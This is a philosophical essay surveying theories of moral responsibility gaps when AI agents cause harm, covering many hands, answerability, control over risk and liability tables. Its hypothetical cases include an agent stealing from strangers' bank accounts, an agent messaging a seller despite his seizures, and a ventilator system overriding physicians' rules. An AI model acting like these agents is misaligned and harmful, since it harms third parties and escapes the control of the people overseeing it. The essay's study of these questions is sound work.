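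This seems to reward companies for removing people, but the insurer's managers are human, and we can still blame them and the company for the managers' decision to have nobody read the claims. Storrs-Fox concludes that companies and regulators should put humans in the right places and, as far as possible, let AI agents act only as members of groups that include humans.

### Is the AI gap really a problem of many hands?

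Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that responsibility gaps from new AI systems are nothing more than these two older problems, many hands and collective agency. An extended abstract from 2024, also called *Uncovering the Gap*, sets out the steps. The gap supposedly arises because no person has the control that responsibility requires. What follows depends on what kind of agent the AI system is:

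1. If it is a moral agent and can be responsible, we should understand it as a responsible collective agent, as some philosophers understand a company.
2. If it is a moral agent but cannot be responsible, the gap reduces to the problem of many hands.
3. If it is not a moral agent at all, the gap again reduces to the problem of many hands.

The second and third steps are plausible, because if the machine cannot be responsible, only people can be, and usually many people contributed. Llorca Albareda still thinks AI makes a difference, because people now have to answer for things that earlier technologies lacked, such as huge training databases and the criteria used in training, and because AI systems are more numerous and widespread than other technologies.

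A case with one human and one machine is a good test of the argument. In the piano case, a woman's agent negotiated with a seller every night and carried on after he wrote that losing sleep gave him seizures. Suppose instead that no company was involved, and that a retired engineer built and trained the agent alone, tested it for fraud, threats and lying, and told it to buy the piano. The agent sends the same messages, and the seller has the same seizure. If the engineer took every reasonable precaution, there may still be a responsibility gap, but it can't be explained by responsibility being spread over many people, because only one person built and instructed the agent.

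Llorca Albareda could reply that nobody builds an AI system alone. The engineer used other people's chips, programming tools and probably text. This is true, but those people did nothing wrong and had no connection with the seller. Including them makes the list of contributors longer but doesn't explain why he feels wronged.

One could also reply that the engineer and the agent together form a responsible group. Storrs-Fox's condition makes this unlikely. Only the engineer can understand why the seller's message mattered, and the engineer never saw it, so the pair could not apply any moral understanding to the decision to keep writing.

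Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, describes another gap, one that does not depend on how many people are involved. It concerns avatars that run on language models and represent a particular person, for example by translating a lecturer's words during an online talk. Constantinescu distinguishes control over the outcome from control over the process. To gain control over the outcome, which here means reaching an audience that speaks another language, the lecturer has to give up control over the process and let the software choose the words. If the software turns a harmless remark into an insult, the lecturer neither chose the insult nor knew about it.

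A company normally supplies the model, so the case usually involves more than one human and one machine. But the argument would be the same if the lecturer had built the model. Constantinescu also believes the gap can sometimes be closed, because the represented person can be responsible if four conditions hold. These concern the person's understanding of the system, how closely the model has been fitted to that person, a right of veto, and control over the outcome. Someone who types "make money" into a general-purpose agent and comes back a week later would meet few of these conditions.

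The reduction therefore does not hold in every case, although it fits most commercial agents. The one-person case also shows how much harder it is in practice to assign responsibility when many people are involved. The engineer cannot say that testing was somebody else's job or that another company had the relevant information, and can only argue that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. A developer, a deployer and a user can each blame the other two.

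### What changes when one of the hands is a machine

A human official who receives a bad order can refuse it, warn somebody or resign, though many do not. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* notes that people tend to play down the ethical importance of their own acts when several others are involved. But each person in a bureaucracy might still refuse. If an employer tells a clerk to make money and the only quick way is to rob customers, the clerk's conscience may protect the customers even if the employer never thought of them.

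AI agents can refuse some requests, because developers train them to. *Governing AI through character*, a study of the public texts in which the AI company Anthropic describes its model Claude, finds that the company gives Claude reasons for what it asks and authorises it to object. People disagree about whether such an objection comes from a conscience, but a refusal would work equally well for the account holders either way.

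Who is responsible still depends partly on where the refusal comes from. According to the same study, Anthropic keeps control over how much Claude's judgement counts, whereas a clerk's conscience does not come from the employer and may lead the clerk to defy the employer. If a developer decides what its agent will refuse, a failure to refuse is partly a failure of the developer's training or testing. In this respect, having a machine in the chain can make responsibility easier to trace.

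Unlike human clerks, AI agents can also be copies of one another. Five clerks who check the same payment differ in upbringing and temper, so one may notice what the others miss, whereas five agents that run on the same model may all miss the same thing. The figure of three in a billion for five backups depended on independent failures. If all five checks fail in the same cases, the risk is 2%, the same as for one check. A deployer that counts five copies as five safeguards has made an avoidable mistake.

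An official can also answer for a decision afterwards. An inquiry can question her, compare her account with other evidence and recommend her dismissal, and she may feel ashamed when she meets the people she harmed. An AI agent can produce an explanation on request, but it loses nothing if the explanation is false.

Whether this rules out holding a machine to account depends on what accountability is for. *Does Accountability Require Agency?* (Vierkant, 2026) distinguishes accountability that is only a means to good consequences from accountability that must also help the one held to account develop as an agent. Correcting or withdrawing a faulty agent might be enough for the first kind, but it is much less clear that software qualifies for the second. Neither kind gives the account holders what they would get from an official who understood what she had done to them.

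In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant agree that blame has no effect on software, but they consider it the bigger problem that people inside automated organisations are cut off from those they may harm and so rarely have to face them. A bank that replaces a complaints clerk with an AI agent loses someone who could refuse an unfair order and explain the decision later, but it loses much less if the clerk was never allowed to depart from a script or speak to a customer.

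## The view that several people are responsible at once

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had put no lights in the captain's cabin. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann use the disaster to show that when many people contribute to a harm, several of them may be responsible. It may be very hard to work out who is responsible for what, but that does not mean nobody is.

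The people on this list all seem to have done something wrong. Kiener goes further and argues that many people are usually responsible for the harm an AI system causes, even if all of them took proper care. He calls this "responsibility abundance". By responsibility he means answerability rather than blameworthiness.

### Answering for an accident

On Kiener's definition, a person is answerable for something if others can sensibly ask for his or her reasons. An eyewitness only reports what happened, whereas an answerable person has to explain what they were trying to do and why it seemed right. Kiener proposes that two conditions are together enough to make someone answerable for a harm:

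1. The person caused the harm.
2. The person already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

Neither condition mentions fault, so Kiener calls this "strict" answerability, following the legal philosopher Antony Duff.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is alert, sober and careful runs over a child. Williams used the case to describe "agent-regret", the particular sorrow of someone whose own act did the harm. Kiener argues that the driver is answerable to the child's parents, because he caused the death and everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people. The driver owes them an account of what happened, an assurance that he was careful, and an acknowledgement of his part in it. This can be as short as saying that he did his best and failed. He owes it even if the parents already know that he was careful, because they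 may need to hear it from him.

Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. He concludes that the driver is not answerable, because there was nothing wrong with the driver's judgement. Kiener's view differs from strict liability in law, because the driver can still avoid blame by showing that he took care.

Kiener supports his view with an argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason "does not evaporate" when we fail to act on it. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today and doesn't, he should do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow, making it up to them in some other way, or at least apologising. Kiener applies this to the lorry driver. He argues that the driver clearly must not dismiss the death as bad luck, since that would show contempt for the parents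 and harm them a second time. Answering to them avoids this, so Kiener concludes that it is part of what the driver owes. He offers this as the best explanation of how we react to such cases, not as a proof.

A critic could reply that the driver did everything he had reason to do. If his duty was to drive carefully, he fulfilled it and has nothing to make up for. Kiener accepts that the driver met every reasonable expectation, but thinks he still failed because his precautions did not achieve their purpose. This answer works only if the driver had a reason not to hit the child as well as a reason to be careful. He probably did, because the point of driving carefully is to avoid hurting anyone.

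### Many people, each fully answerable

Now suppose an AI system is driving the lorry. Kiener lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and users as people who may contribute to an accident. They share a general duty to guard against the activity's normal risks, and each has more specific duties. For example, engineers should build in fail-safes, and testers should try out rare situations.

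Kiener holds that a person's responsibility does not shrink just because more people are involved. This follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who says that responsibility is not divided up like a pie. If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal, each is fully responsible for the death.

More often, a harm happens only because several contributions combine. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes misclassifies a brief gap in fog as safe conditions. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone.

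The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that people's responsibility is proportionate to their causal contribution, but the size of that contribution depends on one's theory of causation. Suppose two assassins each shoot a victim, and it takes both bullets to kill. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin contributes less than if one bullet had been enough. If it means making a difference, each contributes more, because the victim would have survived if either assassin had not fired. Kiener does not have to choose between these theories, because he thinks answerability does not come in degrees. A larger contribution may still strengthen the duty to answer, and may be a reason to ask that person first.

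Someone whose contribution never took effect is not responsible for the harm. Suppose a glitch in Dan's settings makes a car speed up and crash, and Carol's faulty backup system would have done the same if his settings hadn't. Only Dan is responsible for the crash.

### Who answers for the bank theft

In version 2 of the bank theft, the user types "make money" and the agent steals it from strangers' accounts. The user, the deployer and the developer all contribute to the theft. Theft is also a normal risk of giving an agent access to money, so on Kiener's view all three have a duty to guard against it. The user has to answer for not specifying how the agent should make money, the deployer for letting it move money without approval, and the developer for how it trained and tested the model.

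The company that made the computer chips also contributed, but it had no duty to guard against theft by software. Kiener's second condition therefore excludes it, which keeps the list of responsible parties from growing indefinitely. A competitor that would have released an equally dishonest agent is like Carol with her unused backup, so it is not responsible for this theft.

All three parties would probably be answerable in versions 1 and 3 too, so answerability alone does not distinguish a user who ordered the theft from one whose agent came up with the idea. To distinguish them, we also need to ask who is to blame.

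The second condition is harder to apply to the piano case, in which an agent's messages at night kept a seller awake and he had a seizure. Nobody had a specific duty to guard against seizures caused by haggling. But the user and the developer plausibly had a duty to guard against harm to the people the agent contacted, and if that is the relevant kind of harm, both are answerable. Kiener does not require anyone to foresee the particular accident. But some foresight is still necessary, because it is hard to see how anyone could have a duty to guard against a kind of harm nobody could have thought of.

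### Do our ordinary practices cope?

The philosophers Köhler, Roughley and Sauer had already questioned in 2017 whether new technology defeats our everyday ways of holding people to account. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies their definition of a responsibility gap to AI agents. Like Da Silva's definition, it covers partial gaps as well as complete ones.

Köhler, Roughley and Sauer divide the arguments for responsibility gaps into those about causation and those about knowledge. They conclude that the causal arguments fail for autonomous machines, just as those arguments fail when many people contribute to a harm. If they are right, the user in version 2 cannot escape responsibility just because the agent's decisions came between the instruction and the theft.

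Lauwaert and Oimann compare two soldiers to defend our ordinary practice of holding people responsible. One kills a terror suspect with a pistol and is clearly responsible. The other approves a drone strike based on information from the drone, which has a manufacturing defect and has identified the wrong person. Most people would probably consider the second soldier less responsible than the first, but still responsible to some extent. Lauwaert and Oimann say that anyone who believes in a responsibility gap must show either what is wrong with this practice or how autonomous systems differ in a way that matters.

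In version 2, we would ordinarily hold the user responsible for choosing to use the agent despite a risk that he or she knew about or should have known about, and that is sensible. But if the user was only slightly careless, we would ordinarily blame him or her only slightly, which may leave a partial gap in responsibility.

### Control over a risk

Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that a military commander has enough of it. On his definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if she can give an order that meets two conditions:

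1. If she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
2. If she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander tells an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a group of soldiers. She controlled whether there was a mission in which it might bomb someone, but not whether it bombed that group, because in a similar situation it might have attacked someone else or nobody. Himmelreich calls the first of these a "probabilistic outcome" and argues that she can be responsible for taking the risk.

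He supports this with two examples. In the first, a killer starts a machine that randomly kills one of two victims. The killer can't control which one dies, but is obviously responsible. In the second, the leader of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader meant well and may deserve no blame, but can still be asked to justify the decision.

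The user in version 2 likewise has to answer for starting an agent that might get money unlawfully, because the user controlled that decision, even without controlling whether the agent emptied these particular accounts. Himmelreich discusses only commanders, but the same reasoning applies to the developer's decision to release the agent and the deployer's decision to let it make payments.

This kind of control is fairly easy to have. Himmelreich describes the outcome that the commander controls as "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", which covers anything the weapon might do once she deploys it. She therefore needs to control only whether she deploys the weapon. In the same sense, the woman who wanted the piano controlled an outcome that included the seller's seizure. Himmelreich admits he has not settled how improbable a result can be and still count, or when a commander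 is also to blame. Until those questions are answered, we can learn little from his account about what the woman did wrong, if anything.

### Parents, dogs and software

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that perhaps nobody is to blame when an autonomous system causes harm, but argues that its makers must take responsibility for it. Goetze compares them to the parents of a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is all right and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger might, we would think they had failed to understand part of what being a parent involves. People expect something similar from the owner of a dog that bites a passer-by.

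Goetze calls this connection "moral entanglement". It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and the behaviour of another person, animal or machine begins. An AI system's developers choose its training data, decide what to reward and judge when training is finished, so its behaviour partly reflects their choices even if they never wanted the harmful act. Its users are entangled too, because they decide where to use it and so what it has to respond to.

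In version 2, the developer's engineers would therefore owe the account holders an apology, an explanation and, where possible, compensation. They should also change the agent so that it does not steal again. The deployer would owe something similar for connecting the agent to a payment system. The user is also entangled, but presumably less so, because typing two words shapes an agent's behaviour much less than months of training do.

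Goetze also wants to explain why developers can take credit for the good their systems do. At present, they can accept that credit while disowning the harm. If the agent had made a fortune honestly, the developer would probably have advertised it, so it would be odd for the same company to say it had nothing to do with the theft.

Goetze's theory is less convincing in claiming that entanglement is stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity. Goetze uses this claim to explain why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their country. But it also suggests that an engineer who loves the job owes the account holders more than a colleague who did the same work only for the salary, which the account holders have no reason to accept. Goetze also argues that engineers should take responsibility because they are best placed to anticipate and correct harm.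 This is a better reason because it applies equally to both engineers.

Goetze's view can also include people who did not contribute to the harm. An employee of a company that pollutes a river may have a reason to apologise even if he had no part in the pollution, although Kiener's first condition would exclude him.

### Does answerability change the subject?

Goetze argues that some other proposals avoid the question of who is morally responsible. Making someone legally liable does not answer it, and treating retraining a machine as a way of blaming it is "changing the subject". A critic could say the same of Goetze, who moves from responsibility for one's own acts to responsibility for the behaviour of something else and so leaves open who is to blame. The same objection applies to Kiener, who relies on answerability, and to Himmelreich in cases where the commander is answerable but not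 to blame.

How serious this problem is depends on what responsibility involves. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the debate depends on how important "reactive attitudes" are. These are feelings, such as resentment and gratitude, that we have towards people because of how they treat us. If being responsible means being a fair target of resentment, a careful developer is not responsible, even if they owe an explanation.

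Himmelreich and Köhler treat the responsibility gap as a problem of conceptual engineering, which means working out what concepts we should use instead of only analysing the ones we have. On this approach, we can replace one concept of responsibility with another if the new one serves the purpose we need it for. The objection then becomes a question of whether answerability can serve the purpose of blame.

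Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only if responsibility is missing and we need it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this is not a gap, because we don't expect anyone to be. He first insists that strict answerability is real moral responsibility, so responsibility is not missing. He then argues that even if he is wrong about this, a fair and workable system in which people answer for harm would leave no further need for blame. Such a system would encourage care and help people trust new technology, and we could still blame anyone whose answers revealed a fault. Kiener challenges those who believe in gaps to explain what else blame is needed for.

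This is a good reply when everyone took care, because blaming any of them would be unfair and the victims can hardly demand it. Kiener's approach is also a sensible way to begin an investigation. In version 2, the developer might have to admit that it never tested whether the agent would steal, and the account holders would then have someone to blame.

But the second part of the reply is about whether we need more blame, not whether anyone deserves it. A partial gap can therefore remain, though Kiener has given us a reason to worry about it less.

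Another difficulty, even if we care only about answers, is that the people who have to answer for an AI agent's harmful act did not decide on it. The lorry driver can explain why he was driving as he was, and his driving killed the child. The piano seller wants to know why the messages kept coming after he had written about his seizures. The woman can explain why she used an agent, and the developer can explain how it tested the agent, but neither can give a reason for continuing the messages, because neither decided to continue them. On Kiener's view they are both answerable for the seizure, but they could both answer honestly and fully without telling the seller what he most wants to know.

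### When everyone must answer

Kiener accepts that an abundance of responsibility also causes problems. Suppose 200 people contributed to the agent and it stole from 50 account holders. If every account holder could demand an answer from every contributor, the contributors would owe 10,000 answers. That is impractical, but Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out only a few contributors.

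Kiener's solution is for somebody to volunteer to be responsible. He and the philosopher David Enoch have argued that people can make themselves responsible for something by declaring that they are. The usual objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener answers that the volunteer was already answerable, and the declaration only gives other people permission to single that person out. The volunteer does not have to take on undeserved blame, unlike the office-holder in Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, who accepts responsibility in advance.

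Volunteers may be hard to find, though, and a company might put forward someone who knows very little. Picking people out may also be less unfair than Kiener suggests. He says himself that it may be right to approach those with more responsibility first. The account holders could also start with the deployer, and this would not be arbitrary, because the deployer knows which tools the agent had and probably has a record of what the agent did.

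Leibo and colleagues warn that responsibility for autonomous agents may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". On Kiener's view, nobody can avoid responsibility by blaming the others, because another person's part in the theft does not reduce one's own. Whatever the developer did, the user still has to explain why they gave the agent no instructions about means.

The case is harder when every party gives a good answer. Suppose a theft occurs in the earlier example, where five careful parties each carry a separate 2% risk and the combined risk is about 9.6%. Each party could truthfully tell the account holders that it had taken the usual precautions and that the failure was beyond its control. The account holders would still not know why anyone thought the combined risk was acceptable. Only an overseer of the kind Thompson proposes could explain that.

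Such a letter also takes a company very little effort to write. If the company owes only an explanation, it can prepare one before it releases the agent, so the duty to answer gives it little reason to make the agent safer.

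## Whether the gap comes from how the chain is described

Two people can agree on every fact about a harm and still disagree about who is responsible for it, because they describe the chain of events differently. If a user types "make money" and the agent then steals from strangers' bank accounts, one accurate description is that the user only typed two harmless words. Another is that the user gave software access to money and never said what it must not do. Someone who hears only the first description may well conclude that the theft was nobody's fault.

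We could test whether an apparent responsibility gap is real by checking whether it remains under every fair description of the same facts. If a fair description removes it, the gap came from how the facts were described. A fair description includes everyone who had a duty to prevent the harm, without being so broad that it makes everyone responsible for everything. It also addresses the victims' question rather than an easier one.

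### Counting people or counting cases

Krook describes five scenarios in which an AI agent commits a crime with the help of people it hires online. By Krook's count, the party in question is clearly liable in only 1 of 20 outcomes, may be liable depending on knowledge, intent or negligence in 10, and is not liable in 9. Krook concludes that there is a clear responsibility gap and that the law needs reform.

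The 20 outcomes are not 20 crimes. Krook asks about the same four parties in each of the five scenarios:

| Scenario | Is the user liable? | The developer? | The hired people? | The AI agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user has a lawful goal, but the agent commits a crime | No | No | If they knew | No |
| The user orders the crime | Yes | Possibly, for negligence | If they knew | No |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | If they knew | No |
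| Several users instruct the agent together | If they intended it | Unlikely | If they knew | No |
| Agents pass the work on to other agents | If they intended it | Very unlikely | If they knew | No |

The totals match if "unlikely" counts as a maybe and "very unlikely" as a no. Five of the nine negative outcomes are then for the AI agent, which cannot be liable in any scenario under present law. If Krook had also listed an innocent bank and an innocent landlord in each scenario, only 1 of 30 outcomes would be clear liability, even though the crimes would be the same.

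A responsibility gap is a case in which nobody is responsible, so it makes more sense to count scenarios. Each of the table's five scenarios has at least one party who could be liable. The user is clearly liable in one, and in the other four somebody is liable if they had the necessary knowledge or intention.

Krook enters "no" for the unidentified user only because the police cannot find them or prove what they wanted. As with the anonymous user in version 1, this is not a responsibility gap. When several users instruct the agent together, those who knew about the whole crime and intended it are guilty of it, and those who knew only part are generally responsible for that part. Any two who agreed to commit the crime are also guilty of conspiracy, even if the agent never carries it out.

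Krook compares a chain of agents, each passing work to the next, with a terrorist organisation made up of isolated cells. Each agent has information about only its own part of the plan, and nobody can prosecute an agent for its part. If we count each agent's act separately, none of the acts has a defendant. But Krook accepts that a user who set up the agents to commit a crime is liable. We can treat the whole operation as that user's crime, committed with a complicated tool.

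Counting by scenario has a weakness too, because "if they knew" covers two different cases. In the scenario with the lawful goal, the user asks for lots of money and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The people it hired are guilty if they knew what they were building, but if they did not, nobody is guilty on Krook's analysis. The recount therefore does not eliminate every gap. It also gives no estimate of how common gaps will be, because all five scenarios are hypothetical.

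It can also hide a partial gap in Da Silva's sense. Suppose the only guilty person in the pyramid scheme is a man who booked a meeting room for it and deliberately asked no questions. Somebody is liable, so the scenario no longer counts as a gap, but hardly anyone would think his guilt matches the harm the whole scheme did.

Whether we treat a company as one party or many also matters. Thousands of employees may have worked on an agent without any of them knowing enough to be reckless. Krook explains that UK criminal courts look for a senior person who represents the company's "controlling mind and will". An Australian approach called Systems Intentionality lets a court find a company's state of mind in its policies and practices. Krook suggests that a developer with a poor safety culture and no proper testing could be reckless as a company under this approach.

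A list of what each engineer knew may leave out that somebody at the company decided how much testing to do, or let the question drop. Treating the company as one party takes this into account, so it changes more than the wording. But if the testing was good, the company is not at fault even when treated as one party.

We can also treat the harm as one thing or as several. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites Braham and van Hees's result that a group decision leaves either a gap or fragmented responsibility unless one person controls it. If we look for one person responsible for the whole theft, we may therefore find nobody, even though a different person may be responsible for each part.

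### Where the chain begins

The last act in the bank theft is a transfer made by software. If we start the story there, we will find nobody to blame. Philosophers often look further back, a method they call tracing. Lauwaert and Oimann, for example, hold the driver with epilepsy responsible because he chose to drive.

Krook's table for the pyramid scheme lists the user's act as prompting the agent to complete a task. But Krook also explains that an agent can hire people only if the user has given it credit card details or a login, and the user in this case returns weeks after giving the instruction to find the scheme running. "Asked an agent for money" and "gave an agent a credit card and did not check on it for weeks" can describe the same conduct, but only the second shows that the user may have been careless.

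*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that manages a hospital's ventilators. The system moves ventilators between patients based on its own forecasts, against the physicians' rules, and a patient dies. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that existing frameworks have no satisfactory answer to who is accountable, since the physician did not make the decision and the developer could not foresee this specific outcome. But the system could override the physicians' rules only because somebody at the hospital or the supplier gave it that power or failed to remove it. The example never mentions that person, and we would need to know more before blaming them.

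The user has an interest in starting the causal chain with the developer's training of the model, and the developer has an interest in starting it with the user's instruction. Krook considers jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The developer could argue that the user's act breaks the chain of causation. Krook would accept this only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise a company could have weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them.

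It is also unclear how far back to trace responsibility. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyses the problem with Promise Theory, which models a system as parts that make promises to one another and accept them. It argues that when many AI agents are involved, there may be no single logical point at which to stop. Investigators might find a single culprit, but they would more likely have to settle for a compromise. The paper adds that operating an agent under a negligent policy could shift the balance of blame.

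Negligence gives us a reason to stop at some decisions and not others. We should trace the harm back to any decision where someone failed to do what they should have. The user's parents are also part of the theft's causal history, but they had no duty to prevent it.

Tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision works only if someone was at fault in making that decision. The driver with epilepsy is responsible because he knew the danger and could have stayed at home. If he had never had a seizure and had no reason to expect one, tracing the crash back to when he started the car would not make him responsible. Tracing therefore works well when someone carelessly gave an agent unlimited access to money. If every earlier decision was reasonable, there is no one to blame, however far back we go.

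### Is responsibility a fixed amount?

Some descriptions treat responsibility as a fixed amount, so that one party's larger share leaves less for the others. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, applies this idea to chains of AI agents. A principal, which may be a person or another agent, gives a task to agent 1, which passes it to agent 2, and so on. At each step, the party that delegates hands over a fraction of its authority. This fraction, a, is 0 if it keeps full control and 1 if it hands over everything. Agent j's share of the accountability is:

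w_j = (a_1 × a_2 × … × a_j) × (1 − a_(j+1))

The first bracket is the authority that reaches agent j, and the second is the fraction that agent j keeps. The last agent in the chain keeps everything it receives, so its share is the product of all the a's.

Suppose there are three agents and every a is 0.9. Agent 1's share is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and agent 2's is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Agent 3's is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so nearly three-quarters of the accountability falls on software that nobody can punish.

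Sun mistakenly states that the shares always add up to one. In this example they add up to 0.9. If P_j is the product of the first j fractions, every share except the last equals P_j − P_(j+1), and the last equals the final P. The shares therefore add up to P_1, which is a_1, because the other terms cancel. The missing amount, 1 − a_1, is the authority the principal kept. If the principal is the user, the formula leaves out the person whose instruction started the chain.

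The principal's 0.1 is easy to add, but the formula has a bigger problem, which is that the principal's share shrinks as the principal hands over more authority. Under the formula, a user who turns off every request for approval has an a_1 of 1 and so bears no responsibility, while a more cautious user who checks some of the payments bears a little. If handing over so much authority was careless, the first user should bear more than the second. The formula may be a reasonable record of who made the final decision, but it does not establish who is to blame.

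Tibebu and Shemtaga also treat responsibility as a fixed amount, and they derive a gap from it. They propose four rules:

1. Only parties that contributed causally to an outcome can bear responsibility for it.
2. A party's share cannot be greater than the probability with which it could foresee that type of outcome.
3. At least one party must bear more than a trivial share.
4. The shares must add up to one.

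They prove, within their model, that no division of responsibility can satisfy all four rules if people and AI agents react to one another in a loop and the agents are autonomous enough. An agent's autonomy is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the agent acts more outside human approval and as its beliefs depend less on those of its human supervisors. If the least autonomous AI agent in a loop scores L, the loop has outcomes that no member can foresee with a probability above 1 − L. Its n members together can therefore bear at most n × (1 − L) of the responsibility for such an outcome. If this is less than one, some responsibility is left over.

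One of the paper's examples is a hypothetical trading firm with ten people and eight AI agents, where the smallest loop has three members. If L rises to 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility and the three together at most 0.9, so at least a tenth belongs to nobody.

Tibebu and Shemtaga say that their impossibility result arises because they divide responsibility among individuals. The impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole contributed to the outcome, as some relational traditions such as Ubuntu ethics might hold. They also say that responsibility can always be divided when there is no loop. Oddly, this means that an agent that adjusts to its supervisor's comments may leave a gap, while an equally autonomous agent that ignores them leaves none.

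The rules can conflict even without AI. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at somebody and fires, killing the victim. He could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so under the rules he can bear at most a sixth of the responsibility. The shares must add up to one, but nobody else can bear the rest. Yet the man is plainly responsible for the killing. The case has no loop, so Tibebu and Shemtaga ought to be able to divide the responsibility, but their method assumes that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least one. The apparent gap comes from the rules, which wrongly limit the man's responsibility to the probability of death he could foresee.

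The alternative is to hold each person fully responsible for their own fault. Kiener likewise rejects the idea that people divide up a fixed amount of responsibility. If the developer skipped a test and the deployer set no spending limit, the developer is fully responsible for skipping the test, however careless the deployer was. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention a legal doctrine, joint and several liability, that fits this view better than their own. It allows a court to hold each of several defendants liable for all of a harm that the court cannot divide between them. The account holders can still collect their money only once, because they lost a definite sum, but the total amount of blame need not be fixed in the same way.

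Treating responsibility as a fixed amount can also hide a gap. If the shares have to add up to one, they must all be assigned, even if some go to software or to a person who took every care. On the own-fault view, the total depends on what people did. If three people knowingly commit a theft together, each is fully to blame for it. When a theft results from a small mistake by each of them, they may together deserve less blame than the theft seems to call for, and if nobody was at fault, there is no blame.

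### This theft, or a risk of theft

The more broadly we describe a harm, the more people could have foreseen it. Hardly any user could predict a theft from a particular stranger's account, but anyone can predict that something might go wrong.

In Tibebu and Shemtaga's model, someone first has to sort outcomes into types, and the choice of type changes the limit on the deployer's responsibility. Suppose the deployer thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent will take money from strangers' bank accounts, a 3% chance that it will take money unlawfully in any way, and a 20% chance that it will cause somebody any loss. The deployer can then bear at most 1% of the responsibility for the same theft on the narrowest description and 20% on the broadest of these. If the type included anything the agent might do once in service, the limit would rise to 100%.

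A very narrow description of the harm unfairly excuses almost everyone, since nobody foresees a harm in every detail, and a very broad one unfairly makes the deployer responsible for whatever happens. A reasonable compromise is to describe the harm just specifically enough that people can work out what precautions to take. "Taking other people's money" is specific enough, unlike "something going wrong", because it gives the deployer a reason to restrict payments and the developer a reason to test for theft.

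Several critics of responsibility gaps focus on the risk rather than the harm, as Himmelreich does with the military commander. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp ask whether the risk was morally acceptable. On their approach, every harm is either blameless or somebody's fault, so there can be no gap.

But being responsible for a risk is not quite the same as being responsible for a harm. Suppose two users type "make money" with equally little thought and give their agents the same access. One agent steals from strangers, and the other sells old books. If blame depends only on the risk, both users deserve the same fairly small amount, because they were equally careless. The victims, however, want to know who is responsible for the theft. The user whose agent stole did something wrong by taking the risk, so the gap in responsibility is not complete. But that user may deserve much less blame than a thief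 would, which can leave a partial gap.

### What "responsible" means

People can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether there is a gap, because they mean different things by "responsible". Oimann and Tollon trace much of the dispute to an older one that goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". On the more traditional view, whether people are responsible depends on facts about them, such as whether they had enough control and knowledge, and we should hold them responsible only if they are. On the other view, which many philosophers find in Strawson, our practices of holding one another responsible are more basic. To be responsible is to be treated this way by others, for example by being resented for what one did.

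Oimann and Tollon classify seven authors by these views. Sparrow and Heather Roff believe in responsibility gaps and take the traditional view. Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich also take the traditional view, but Oimann and Tollon count them as sceptics about gaps. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from our practices and think there is no gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from our practices and believes in a gap, and consider the combination highly improbable.

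Starting from our practices, which we can adapt to new machines, may not get rid of responsibility gaps, because these practices can be mistaken. If most people began to blame toddlers, toddlers would not become blameworthy. Philosophers who start from our practices usually answer that blame must also be fitting, meaning there is the right kind of reason for it. But this makes a gap possible again, because people who lose their savings may have good reason to feel resentment even if nobody connected with the agent is a fitting target for it.

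Evidence also suggests that people attribute moral responsibility to robots, and experiments suggest that describing a machine as several parts can shift the blame. Oimann and Tollon think such evidence most threatens the position of authors like Tigard. If our practices determine who is responsible, these authors have to take seriously the idea that we should blame robots. Blaming robots would nominally close the gap, but the account holders would gain little.

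The two concepts Veluwenkamp proposes in place of the responsibility gap suit Krook's scenarios well. The case of the unidentified user is an "epistemic responsibility gap", because somebody may be to blame but we cannot tell who. The pyramid scheme is better described as a "control misalignment", because the agent had more control than it should have. This distinction is useful in practice because better records would help identify the user but would not have prevented the pyramid scheme.

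However, changing the concept does not remove the hardest cases. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose a second-order "duty of moral control", which can naturally be read as a duty to make sure an agent has, or at least imitates, the moral control it ought to have. Anyone who neglects this duty is to blame in the ordinary way. But people may do everything they reasonably can and still end up with an agent that lacks moral control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this a control gap, and nobody is to blame for it.

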